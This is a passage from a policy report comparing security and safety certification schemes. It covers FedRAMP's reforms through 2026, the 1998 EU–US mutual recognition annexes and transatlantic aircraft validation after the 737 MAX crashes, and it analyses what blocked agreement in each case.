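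Agencies share the security evidence, but each decides for itself whether to use a service. If the Treasury has approved a payroll service, the Department of Labor can read the same test results and still decide that its own records are too sensitive to store there. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement usually have less evidence, because they accept a foreign certificate without seeing the evaluator's full report.

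The sharing worked for services that FedRAMP authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that the 24 largest agencies increased their authorisations by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. In the 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025), agencies reused existing files for 350 new authorities to operate. But nine of the 24 agencies told GAO that they were also using cloud services without a FedRAMP authorisation, although OMB requires one. GAO had already recommended that OMB monitor compliance properly, and OMB had not yet done so.

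### Someone has to go first

Until 2024 a provider could enter FedRAMP through the Joint Authorization Board or through an agency that sponsored it by doing the first review. The board was made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, and it selected services partly by how many agencies already used them. A provider that the board turned down needed an agency sponsor.

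An agency that sponsors a cloud service pays for the first security review, which other agencies can then reuse. Suppose that review takes $300,000 of staff time, and each later agency spends $50,000 reading the file. Ten agencies would then spend $750,000 in total, instead of $3 million if each did its own full review. But the first agency pays six times as much as any other, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first.

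Providers told GAO that agency sponsors were hard to find. Agencies said that they lacked the money and staff to sponsor anyone, and that providers often arrived without understanding the process or finishing their documents. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied on other departments' work. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) found that officials at 15 of 24 agencies still had difficulty buying FedRAMP-authorised services.

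New companies also needed a government customer to become authorised, but many contracts were hard to win without an authorisation. In July, the Department of Veterans Affairs tried to ease this by clarifying that a provider does not need an existing certificate to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

### Paper, cost and waiting

The six agencies and 13 providers that GAO questioned put the cost of authorisation at anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. The range is wide partly because they counted different things, and OMB had never told them what to count. GAO could not say how much an authorisation typically cost, or whether OMB was meeting its goal of reducing the cost.

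BSA, the software lobby that opposed the EU's ownership rules, said in 2023 that FedRAMP reviews of new products often took 12 to 18 months. BSA's members wanted faster reviews, so it had a reason to overstate the delay, but FedRAMP itself gives a longer figure. It says that by late 2024 a newcomer that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

Providers also had to get permission before making a significant change to a service, and BSA put the wait at four to 12 months. If a company added a better way of detecting intruders to its commercial service in January, its government customers might not get it until the autumn, and they would be less secure in the meantime. Many providers kept a separate version for the government, which FedRAMP describes as less effective and more expensive than the commercial one. Nearly every service authorised in the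 2023 and 2024 fiscal years was of this kind.

The Common Criteria have the same trouble with products that change faster than laboratories can evaluate them, and cloud services change faster still. Providers also complained to GAO about inconsistency among evaluators, although the evaluators all worked in one country, to one set of controls and under the same accreditation rules.

### The Defense Department kept its own levels

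The Defense Department helped run FedRAMP from the start but kept a separate system for its own cloud services. It sorts them into "Impact Levels", which run up to level 6 for classified information, and adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's for the more sensitive unclassified work. A company with a high FedRAMP authorisation can therefore face another review before the armed forces use its service. According to GovDataHosting, a hosting company, people constantly confused FedRAMP's "moderate" and "high" with the military levels because the two systems used such similar terms.

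For providers this is duplication, but it also made FedRAMP easier to agree on, because the civilian agencies never had to persuade the military that their top level was good enough for a weapons programme. France had no such assurance about SecNumCloud, which covers far more than defence.

### The 2022 act and the presumption of adequacy

For its first 11 years, FedRAMP operated under a budget office memo. Congress put it into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022. The act also replaced the Joint Authorization Board with a FedRAMP Board and created a committee of public- and private-sector members to advise on improving the process.

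The act's most important rule for sharing is the presumption of adequacy. When a service has a FedRAMP authorisation, other agencies must presume that its security assessment is good enough for their own authority to operate. An agency head can add security requirements only after finding a demonstrable need for them. The agency remains responsible for its own systems.

The presumption means that a department must give reasons for asking for more than the existing authorisation provides. Suppose the Department of Education wants to use a document service that the Treasury has already approved. If agencies were merely invited to reuse the Treasury's file, a cautious security officer could order a fresh round of tests without having to justify them. Under the presumption, the officer starts from that file. The department can still insist on holding its own encryption keys for student loan records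 if its head can show why those records need it.

The CCRA's members made a similar promise, which each can escape through its own regulations, but Congress can bind agencies as no state can bind another. The presumption covers only the assessment, however, so each agency can still decide that the remaining risk is too high or that it prefers another product. It also doesn't help a service that has no authorisation yet, and getting the first one was the harder part.

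### The 2024 memo and the gap it left

OMB published draft guidance under the act in October 2023 and the final version, memo M-24-15, in July 2024, 19 months after the act passed. The memo rescinded the 2011 policy and introduced "program authorisation", in which FedRAMP itself approves a service and no agency has to sponsor it. OMB also told FedRAMP to let providers make changes without asking permission for each one, and to move towards machine-readable evidence.

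The transition caused problems because the Joint Authorization Board stopped taking decisions for nearly a year, leaving providers who had spent money on that route with no way to proceed. Congresswoman Nancy Mace complained in September 2024 that the administration had closed one path before opening another. Nearly 90 services were waiting for a decision at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, and FedRAMP planned to authorise 50 that year. At that rate the queue would have taken almost two years to clear even with no new entrants, and 77 more services entered the process during the year.

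In December 2024 FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. The new board also agreed that final reviewers should check whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to remove every risk themselves. By the end of the fiscal year the programme had authorised 131 services by the traditional route, more than a third of its total for the previous 13 years. Final reviews took under 30 days.

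Those gains were large, and they came before any new technology. FedRAMP got faster partly by doing less in its last step, much as the CCRA's members kept their agreement going by requiring less of one another.

### FedRAMP 20x: a written account against an automated check

GSA announced a new kind of assessment, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It replaces most of the written explanations with Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service must be able to do. Each indicator summarises several NIST controls, according to the first draft, which FedRAMP published for comment that April.

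For example, a provider should make everyone who can change its service log in with strong multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a physical security key. Under the traditional method, the provider writes a paragraph stating that all administrators do this. An evaluator reads the company's policy, checks perhaps 25 of 400 accounts, and saves some screenshots. The paragraph goes into a file of several hundred pages. If, two months later, an engineer creates an emergency account without a key, the file becomes inaccurate and may stay that way until the next annual assessment.

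Under 20x, the provider could write a small program that checks its login system every hour, lists all accounts that can change the service, and counts those without a security key. The indicator is true if the count is zero and false otherwise. The emergency account would show up within the hour. The evaluator no longer has to sample accounts, but does have to read the program and find out whether it checks the right sources and what happens if the login system fails to respond.

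In the first 20x pilot, FedRAMP asked providers to mark each indicator true, false or partial, supply evidence that both people and computers could read, and have an evaluator verify it. Providers did not need an agency sponsor. FedRAMP has described the traditional method as a "point-in-time assessment" based mainly on filed paperwork, whereas 20x aims for evidence that always reflects the service's current state.

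### Two pilots

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to September 2025 | 18 November 2025 to end of March 2026 |
| Level | Low | Moderate |
| Who could enter | Any provider of cloud-native software | Providers that had passed phase 1, priority AI services, and compliance tools in critical demand |
| Submissions | 26 | 14 |
| Results | FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 during the pilot | First authorisations on 6 March 2026, and six more providers by 27 April |

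The phase 1 figures come from FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, and the phase 2 figures come from the equivalent account for that phase (FedRAMP, 2026). Other official counts differ slightly. FedRAMP's summary of the fiscal year lists 27 submissions and 13 authorisations, while GAO mentions 12 initial authorisations.

FedRAMP (2025) pointed out in August that the 26 entrants outnumbered all the services that the old board had processed in its last four years. That comparison makes the pilot look better than it was, because the 26 had only applied, and only for the lowest impact level. The largest group also sold compliance software to other companies, so a FedRAMP label was unusually valuable to them as advertising. Still, so many applications within three months are good evidence that the need for a sponsor had been holding providers back.

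Once providers no longer needed a sponsor, they queued for FedRAMP's own reviewers instead. The reviewers got through only half of the submissions before the first pilot ended, and the government shutdown of 1 October to 13 November 2025 then stopped them from meeting providers. For phase 2, FedRAMP restricted entry and took only three companies in the first group. This made the second pilot more manageable, but it left little evidence of how 20x copes with open demand at the moderate level.

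### The 2026 rules and the lettered classes

On 4 May 2026 FedRAMP replaced the word "authorisation" with "certification" and its impact levels with classes A to D. The new term describes the existing roles more clearly, because FedRAMP certifies a service and each agency authorises its own use of it. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 followed on 24 June, according to FedRAMP's change log (2026).

| Class | Replaces | Applications for 20x opened | Full 20x certificates by 3 November 2026 | Pilot certificates |
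|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", a preliminary status | 3 August 2026 | 7 | None |
| B | Low | 31 August 2026 | None | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 31 August 2026 | 1 | About 14 |
| D | High | Not yet open | None | None |

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certificate and that OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a pilot one. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic and Cisco, had started the process at the time of the article.

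Class A is meant for newcomers. A company can apply with an existing commercial audit, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers how well its controls worked over a period. Once it has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving up to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, 2026). This partly solves the circular problem, because a company can now get its first certificate before it has a federal customer. In August, FedRAMP also opened a temporary route for providers on the traditional path that had lost their sponsor.

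In August 2025 FedRAMP expected to make 20x widely available at the low and moderate levels by January 2026, but it opened them seven months late. Providers on the traditional path resisted some of the changes. FedRAMP had proposed that they too supply evidence in machine-readable form, but after public comment it decided to require the comprehensive version only for Class D.

The programme is stricter about what happens after certification. From 7 December 2026, every certified provider must follow new rules on evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities. Providers that do not comply can keep their certificates until 7 March 2027 under a correction plan that all agencies can see, after which FedRAMP will revoke them. This is a real advance on the Common Criteria if FedRAMP does revoke the certificates.

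### The most sensitive class

Class D covers systems whose failure could cause catastrophic harm, including deaths. FedRAMP set out its plan for the class in September 2026 in *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*. A pilot would admit at most ten providers, and each would first need a full Class C certificate. The rules would be tougher than the traditional ones for the high level, and FedRAMP expects few commercial services to make the investment.

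Applications for the pilot were due to open on 1 December, but FedRAMP announced on 16 November that it would delay the pilot until January 2027, and this phase will now last until at least June 2027, according to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a page by the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance. The firm also reports that FedRAMP will take no new applications on the traditional path after 11 June 2027. If both dates hold and Class D is not open by then, a new service for the most sensitive work will have no way to become certified. That would repeat the mistake of 2024, when one route closed before the next was ready. FedRAMP could prevent this gap by extending the traditional path, and probably will if Class D is late.

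FedRAMP proposes a new group of indicators that would require Class D providers to track and report foreign ownership, control or influence. The detailed proposal from October leaves each agency to decide whether what a provider reports is acceptable. ENISA's 2020 draft for the EU cloud scheme took much the same approach. This approach is easier to accept in the United States, where the most important providers are American and agencies can settle difficult cases without a vote of 27 governments.

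### People and money

In September 2025, FedRAMP called hiring and keeping qualified staff its "single biggest risk". It had nearly ten full-time vacancies that it could not fill during a federal hiring freeze. Extra money from the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law, had run out just as demand grew, and several of the programme's plans from early 2024 had assumed a much larger budget. In August 2025 it got permission to add five people from a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, and alumni of that fellowship now make up a significant part of its federal team.

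FedRAMP's leadership has also been unsettled. In August 2026, GSA was about to reinstate the programme's director (Robles, 2026, *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles*). The 2022 act expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it. In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*, Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia presents the current overhaul as a chance to deliver better technology and stronger security. If the act lapses, the presumption of adequacy would end with it, and OMB would have to rely on guidance that the next administration could rewrite.

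FedRAMP says it wants to certify thousands of services. In the first pilot, its reviewers finished 13 in the four months after submissions opened. At that pace, the nearly 100 products now in the process would take about two and a half years. Reviews should now be much faster because the reviewers have more experience, the submissions are easier to read, and there are more staff. A reasonable test is whether FedRAMP decides most of those cases by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, review capacity will still be the limit despite automated evidence, because people still have to judge whether the automation is any good.

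### Does faster review mean weaker assurance?

FedRAMP's final review now takes under a month instead of a year or more, but it may simply be less thorough, since FedRAMP narrowed what its reviewers look for. The provider still chooses and pays its evaluator, an arrangement Anderson blamed for lenient Common Criteria evaluations, and under 20x the provider also designs the automated checks. FedRAMP welcomed the resulting variety as an escape from "checkbox compliance", but admitted in its account of phase 2 that evaluators were unsure how deeply and widely they had to test. NIAP instead prescribed the tests.

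FedRAMP responds that the slow reviews were not especially good at finding problems. Reviewers examined documents that described a service as it had been months earlier, and providers had a reason to prepare for the audit and relax afterwards. The programme's director, Pete Waterman, said at an industry event that companies should "stop thinking about FedRAMP as a compliance bar", according to MeriTalk. He wants them to use it to set security goals and measure their progress. FedRAMP also says that 20x improved confidence and overall security in the first pilot, though it was judging its own work.

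The reply is convincing about how current the evidence is, but less so about how deeply the service is tested. An hourly check of 400 accounts is better than a yearly check of 25, and most of the old delay went into paperwork and queues, which protected nobody. But the login program confirms that a known safeguard is on for the accounts it can see. It will miss an administrator's account at a supplier if nobody configured it to check there, and it would not have found a flaw like ROCA, which researchers discovered by looking for weaknesses. Finding such flaws requires skilled people to attack the service, and they are as scarce for FedRAMP as for the European smart-card laboratories.

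FedRAMP's published figures cannot settle the matter, because they mostly count submissions, meetings and certificates. Since July 2026, its public register has not shown how often agencies reuse each certificate, and the programme says it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot services. A better test would have the same team attack a sample of services from both routes and compare what it found. If the 20x services did as well or better, there would be much less reason to worry about speed, at least for Classes B and C.

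Security also depends on what agencies do with the evidence. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. Agencies did not always read the security reports providers were already sending them. Under 20x they will get far more information much faster, but an account without a security key will stay open to attackers until the provider fixes it or someone at an agency notices and insists on a fix.

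## Two comparisons: the 1998 EU–US mutual recognition agreement and aircraft certification

The EU's cloud scheme, the Common Criteria arrangement and FedRAMP all stalled in some way, but these cases alone cannot show what causes stalling, because schemes that work may have faced the same problems and overcome them. Smart cards in Europe are the only clear success among the cases so far, so this section looks outside computing. In 1998 the European Union and the United States signed a single agreement covering six industries, which worked in some of them and failed in others. Their aircraft regulators have relied on each other's work for decades, and continued to do so after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that the American regulator had missed a fatal flaw.

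### One agreement, six industries

In the early 1990s, American companies worried that the EU's new single market would put them at a disadvantage. Together with large European companies, they lobbied to let products be sold on both sides of the Atlantic after a single test. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion.

The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States fell well short of that. It consisted of a common framework and an annex for each industry, and it provided the weak form of mutual recognition usual in trade agreements. For example, a Finnish laboratory could test radio equipment for the American market, but only against American rules.

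One department of the European Commission handled all the annexes for the EU. In the United States, each industry's regulator negotiated the annex for that industry (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005, *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*). American trade officials pushed hard for the agreement, but two of the safety agencies had doubts about accepting foreign certificates. The Europeans also had doubts, because the United States had no coordinated system for accrediting evaluators. NIST set up a programme to oversee the evaluators.

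| Annex | American regulator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | FCC | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Never operated; the EU suspended its side in January 2003 |
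| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Never operated; defunct by 2003 |
| Drug factory inspections | FDA | Never fully implemented in its first form; a revised version began in November 2017 |

The same governments signed all six annexes on the same day, under the same general terms, so the different results must come from the industries and the agencies. But six annexes are a small sample, and they differed in several ways.

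### Where the annexes worked

Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device neither disturbs other devices nor suffers from their interference. Testing for it mostly involves measuring signals and comparing them with a limit. Telecommunications equipment also relied increasingly on international standards. Two competent laboratories should therefore get similar results, and a regulator can check a doubtful result by repeating the measurement.

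The industry wanted the annexes, and the FCC was willing to change its procedures. Until 1998 only the FCC could certify new telecommunications equipment, but it then let private laboratories do so. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 evaluators for telecommunications and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. The US trade office's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* includes the formal decisions to list evaluators in both sectors, made by the committee that runs the agreement. Evaluators on both sides can still apply, according to NIST's *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*.

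The telecommunications annex mattered less to American exporters than this suggests. In 1998 the EU relaxed its rules to let suppliers declare their own equipment compliant, so many no longer needed an evaluator.

The annex on boats, which has not operated since 2006, shows how a working arrangement can lapse. American exporters made little use of it because they had long-standing relationships with European evaluators. When the EU added emissions and noise requirements to its boat rules, the annex no longer matched them because it covered only safety.

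### Electrical safety and medical devices

In Europe, both European and American companies could declare most electrical goods safe without outside testing. In the United States, OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, required an approved laboratory to test equipment used in workplaces. The annex would therefore have helped European exporters but done almost nothing for American ones. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found no American business group pressing OSHA to carry out the annex, and the main association of electrical manufacturers had at first opposed it. American laboratories that OSHA had already approved also had a market to protect.

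OSHA complained that the EU had forwarded applications from laboratories in 15 member states after little review, and that most were not in English. It insisted on inspecting the laboratories itself and, from October 2000, on charging for the inspections. The language complaint was reasonable, though the two sides could have resolved it in their joint committee. The EU had the better case on inspections, because the annex committed OSHA to relying on European authorities for visits to European laboratories.

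In its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003* (2003), the Council of the European Union accused the United States of breaking the agreement and suspended the EU's obligations under the annex. The suspension put little pressure on OSHA because American exporters did not need the annex to sell in Europe. The Commission later proposed that OSHA accept suppliers' own declarations. OSHA asked for public comments in October 2008 and refused in December 2010, as reported in Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*.

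The medical devices annex failed more quietly. It gave the two sides three years, from December 1998, to build confidence in each other's evaluators. Neither was ready to approve any by then, so they added two more years. The progress report in FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002) lists only six joint audits of European manufacturers for the next 12 months. The FDA also confirmed in 2002 that one British and one German evaluator met its criteria. At that pace the two sides would have needed many years to approve the "substantial number" of evaluators that the annex required before it could start. By 2003 they had given up on the annex and cooperated informally instead.

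### Drug factories, two decades later

Regulators inspect drug factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, the rules for hygiene, equipment, record-keeping and similar matters. An annex to the 1998 agreement would have let the FDA and European inspectorates use each other's inspection reports. The negotiators could not agree on one definition of good manufacturing practice, so they included both in the text and promised to return to the question. The FDA also found that it would have to study the laws and practices of every member state. The three-year trial period ended without a result.

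The agency already had a reason to want European help. Its officials told Shaffer in 2001 that fewer tests in Europe would leave more resources for products made elsewhere, such as surgical gloves from Malaysia. A heavy workload therefore cannot explain why the annex succeeded only later.

Two changes made more difference. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to give foreign governments certain trade secrets from inspections without the company's written consent, if those governments could protect them. In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its internal audits of national inspectorates. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement I Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes the process. With FDA staff observing, European auditors judged an inspectorate against 78 indicators and watched its inspectors at work in a factory. The FDA then made its own assessment, reading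 sample inspection reports, training records and conflict-of-interest rules. It required an inspectorate to be "capable" of finding and stopping dangerous practices, but not to follow the FDA's procedures. The EU also assessed the FDA.

The revised annex took effect on 1 November 2017, and the FDA initially recognised the inspectorates of seven of today's 27 member states. Germany and the Netherlands were not recognised until June 2019, according to the dates in the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. That may only reflect the order of the audits, but the FDA clearly did not recognise the large countries automatically. A notice from the Belgian medicines regulator, FAMHP's *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections* (2019), announced full recognition of all 28 member states, then including Britain, on 11 July 2019. Companies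 could then stop retesting American-made medicines on arrival in the EU, according to *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections* (Brennan, 2019).

The FDA based the scope of its recognition on what it had seen. In Slovakia it accepts inspections only of plants making one kind of active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. In Malta it excludes factories that make sterile drugs. The annex covers routine inspections but not yet those done to decide whether to approve a new drug, and it excludes vaccines. Both sides can still inspect any factory at any time, and they can draw different conclusions from the same report.

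Unlike most authorities under the Common Criteria, the drug regulators see the inspection reports and can question the people who wrote them. Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish personal trust from "confidence", which also depends on regulators keeping their knowledge of the other side's system up to date. They thought in 2005 that transatlantic progress was slow mainly because the United States could not easily hold its independent agencies and scattered private certifiers to a promise. The FDA was just as independent in 2014, but by then it was doing the checking itself.

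The Commission had concluded in 2004 that mutual recognition did not work unless the two sides first aligned their rules. The evidence for this is mixed. A separate 2004 agreement on marine equipment built on common international rules, and the FDA describes American and European drug quality standards as essentially harmonised. But the FCC's annexes started without a common set of rules, and similar drug standards were not enough for mutual recognition until the regulators had watched each other work.

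### How regulators validate each other's aircraft

Aircraft certification, which people often suggest as a model for regulating AI, goes further. A regulator must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves Boeing's designs first, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves Airbus's first. The other regulator then "validates" the approval and issues its own certificate.

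Under an EU–US safety agreement signed in 2008 that took effect in 2011, the regulator validating an aircraft relies as far as it can on the findings of the regulator that first certified it. It concentrates on what is new or unusual and on points where its own rules differ. If Airbus put a new kind of battery into an otherwise familiar aircraft, the FAA could study the battery closely and accept EASA's findings on the landing gear. For many standard parts, such as seat belts, each side accepts the other's approval without further review.

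The two regulators have similar expertise, and both have reason to cooperate. American airlines fly Airbus aircraft and European airlines fly Boeing ones, so a regulator that held up foreign designs without good reason would hurt its own airlines and invite retaliation. OSHA had no such reason to cooperate. There are also few large aircraft designs, and each takes years to certify, so the same engineers meet repeatedly. Several European national authorities had worked with the FAA in this way before EASA opened in 2003.

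### The 737 MAX

The MAX was an update of an aircraft that had been in service since the 1960s. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

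The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. An international panel of regulators convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS and that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function. EASA had validated the aircraft in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it, so European passengers were exposed to the same mistake, much as the ROCA flaw had passed from one chip into cards made in several countries.

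The product's stability had helped hide the problem. When a design changes slowly, regulators can rely on earlier work, but that also encourages them to treat a new function as a small change to something they already know.

EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the United States did. It then told the FAA its conditions for resuming flights. EASA would approve Boeing's changes without delegating any of that work to the FAA, and would review the design beyond the faulty software. It also wanted a full explanation of the accidents and adequate pilot training. EASA made its own test flights in Vancouver in September 2020.

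The FAA cleared the MAX to fly in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later. Both accepted the same basic repair, but EASA let pilots disconnect a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it temporarily barred the aircraft from some high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to work on a more resilient sensor system. Although the two decisions closely matched, EASA had good reason to do its own review. It could not have known beforehand that it would agree, and after 2019 it could hardly have asked European passengers to rely on the FAA alone.

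Accident investigation gave EASA evidence that security certifiers rarely have. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part. Investigators normally publish their findings. Ethiopia sent its flight recorders to France to have the data extracted, so the Americans did not control the evidence about an American aircraft. The makers of a hacked firewall have no comparable duty to let foreign investigators find out why it failed, and its owner may never notice the attack. But aviation's evidence comes from crashes that kill people, and regulators do not always act on it in time. After the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual but left the aircraft in service, and so did EASA.

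EASA withdrew its trust from one Boeing model for 22 months without abandoning the wider agreement. It went on validating other American designs but said it would do more of its own checking. The EU had suspended the whole electrical safety annex of the 1998 agreement in 2003, to no effect. EASA's refusal had more effect because Boeing needed European customers and because the agency had engineers who could judge the repaired aircraft. Few other regulators had the staff for a full review. China's did not approve the changes until December 2021, during a trade dispute with the United States, and outsiders could not easily tell how much of the delay was about safety.

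## What blocked agreement in each case

Aircraft regulators kept their agreement after two fatal crashes, while the EU has spent seven years failing to adopt a cloud certificate. Six obstacles explain most of the differences among the cases:

- Ownership criteria: the scheme includes requirements about who owns or controls a supplier and which state's law binds it.
- Non-comparable evaluations: one state cannot tell whether another's evaluators test as hard as its own.
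- National security reservation: a state keeps the right to refuse, override or add to a shared certificate on security grounds.
- Displacement of national schemes: a common scheme would replace a national one that a state wants to keep.
- Slow evaluation: the certified version is out of date by the time the certificate arrives.
- Review capacity: there are too few people, or there is too little money, to evaluate products and to check and renew certificates.

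In the table, an obstacle is decisive if the scheme would probably not have stalled without it. It is present if it delayed the scheme, raised its cost or reduced its coverage but was not the main reason for the outcome.

| Case and outcome | Ownership criteria | Non-comparable evaluations | National security reservation | Displacement | Slow evaluation | Review capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
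| EU cloud scheme: not adopted | Decisive | Present | Present | Decisive | Untested | Untested |
| Worldwide Common Criteria: stalled above EAL2 | Absent | Decisive | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| SOG-IS and EUCC smart cards: worked | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| FedRAMP to 2024: could not keep up | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Decisive |
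| Telecoms and electromagnetic annexes: worked | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Electrical safety annex: never operated | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Medical device and drug annexes to 2003: never operated | Absent | Decisive | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Aircraft: worked | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

The EU cloud scheme never issued a certificate, so nobody knows whether its evaluations would have been slow or whether it would have had too few reviewers. The table omits the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act because Parliament and the Council have not agreed on it.

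Doubts about foreign evaluators arose in every case except telecommunications and electromagnetic testing, where laboratories mostly measure a signal against a limit. These doubts also arose in the cases that succeeded, so the parties can evidently overcome them.

### Entries open to dispute

Different governments blocked the EU cloud scheme at different times, so it had two decisive obstacles. Up to twelve governments opposed the scheme while the ownership rules were in the draft. After the rules were removed, France still held it up to protect its national scheme, SecNumCloud. The two obstacles overlap, since the ownership rules are much of what France wanted to keep. But states don't always resist replacing a national scheme. The EUCC replaced France's Common Criteria scheme, and France issued the first two certificates under it. States seem to resist when the replacement leaves out something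 they value.

Non-comparable evaluations count as present in the cloud scheme because Bômont reports that the 2024 draft raised fears of "certification shopping", in which providers would apply in the most lenient member state.

Concern about the consistency of evaluations probably contributed to the 2014 Common Criteria cut, though the United States may also have wanted its own method, and its buying power surely helped. The United States accepts Swedish evaluations of network devices, where a detailed profile prescribes the tests, so it was not rejecting foreign laboratories as such. In 2012 the CCRA Management Committee also recorded that every member, including the two that opposed the EAL2 limit, thought the new profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable.

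FedRAMP was short of both sponsors and reviewers. Incentives partly explain the lack of sponsors, but the queue moved once the programme assigned nearly all its staff to it and narrowed the final review, which suggests that a shortage of reviewers had been holding it up. Ownership criteria are marked absent because the programme admits foreign companies. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Oceans Apart* (2023) contrasts this general openness with the European scheme's focus on digital sovereignty, though openness is easier for a country whose own companies dominate the market.

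For drug inspections, the FDA blamed a lack of resources, but Canada's experience is evidence that review capacity was not the decisive obstacle. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite a finding that Canada evaluated the regulatory systems of all 15 EU member states within a shorter transition period than the American one. Canada may have settled for less evidence, but then the difference was in how much proof of comparability each regulator wanted.

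None of the six obstacles was decisive for the electrical safety annex. OSHA had doubts about European laboratories, as the FCC might have, but no American exporter needed the annex, so nobody pressed OSHA to resolve its doubts.

All four computing schemes have a national security reservation, but it was not the decisive obstacle in any of them. Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that regulators are more willing to recognise each other's work if they can withdraw that recognition. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States preserves each side's regulatory authority, and aircraft regulators can refuse a foreign design on safety grounds. The reservation therefore looks more like a condition of agreement than a barrier to it. The burden falls on suppliers, who cannot be sure that a recognised certificate will get them a sale.

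### Lobbying, weak demand and delay

Large suppliers lobbied hard for and against ownership rules in the EU cloud scheme. American companies wanted the scheme adopted without them, and AmCham EU notes that industry had been calling for adoption since 2021. Eighteen European companies urged governments to keep the rules. Each campaign probably strengthened some governments' resolve, and together they may have made compromise harder, but neither side lobbied against having a scheme.

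The 1998 agreement is better evidence against lobbying as a general explanation, because big companies on both sides wanted the same thing and still lost. The Transatlantic Business Dialogue, a forum of chief executives from more than 100 of the largest American and European firms, campaigned for products to need only one test. It won the support of political leaders, and business lobbying got Congress to put a mutual recognition clause into a 1997 drug law. The FDA's two annexes and OSHA's failed anyway. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the annexes still in operation cover only a fifth of the trade the agreement was expected to help. Lobbying explains part of the electrical safety failure, though, since American manufacturers saw OSHA's certification rules as some protection against foreign competitors.

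Some arrangements lapse because demand for voluntary certificates is weak. American boat builders hardly used their annex, and Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates partly because few vendors and buyers wanted them. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand work well but cover little trade. Correia de Brito and colleagues find it ironic that mutual recognition is easiest in lightly regulated markets, where companies need it least.

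Weak demand does not explain the two best-known stalls. FedRAMP authorisation was nominally compulsory for federal cloud services, and more providers wanted it than the programme could handle. The EU cloud certificate was voluntary, but governments fought over it because member states could make it compulsory.

Ordinary bureaucratic delay accounts for most of the time the cloud scheme took up to mid-2024, but very little of the time since. The EUCC took four and a half years from request to adoption with no serious opponent. The Commission requested the cloud scheme from the same agency, under the same law, in December 2019, so at the EUCC's pace it would have been ready in June 2024. It is now more than two years past that date. The cloud scheme could reasonably have taken longer because it had no SOG-IS to build on, but its technical requirements were already in a published specification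 by April 2024. FedRAMP's 2024 transition, when one route closed before the next had opened, is a clearer case of an administrative mistake.

### What research on mutual recognition and standards adds

Nicolaidis and Shaffer separate the demand for mutual recognition, which comes mainly from companies, from the supply, which depends on regulators' willingness and ability to provide it. They think supply usually determines whether mutual recognition happens. The failed FDA annexes fit this well, and so does FedRAMP, although it involved only one government.

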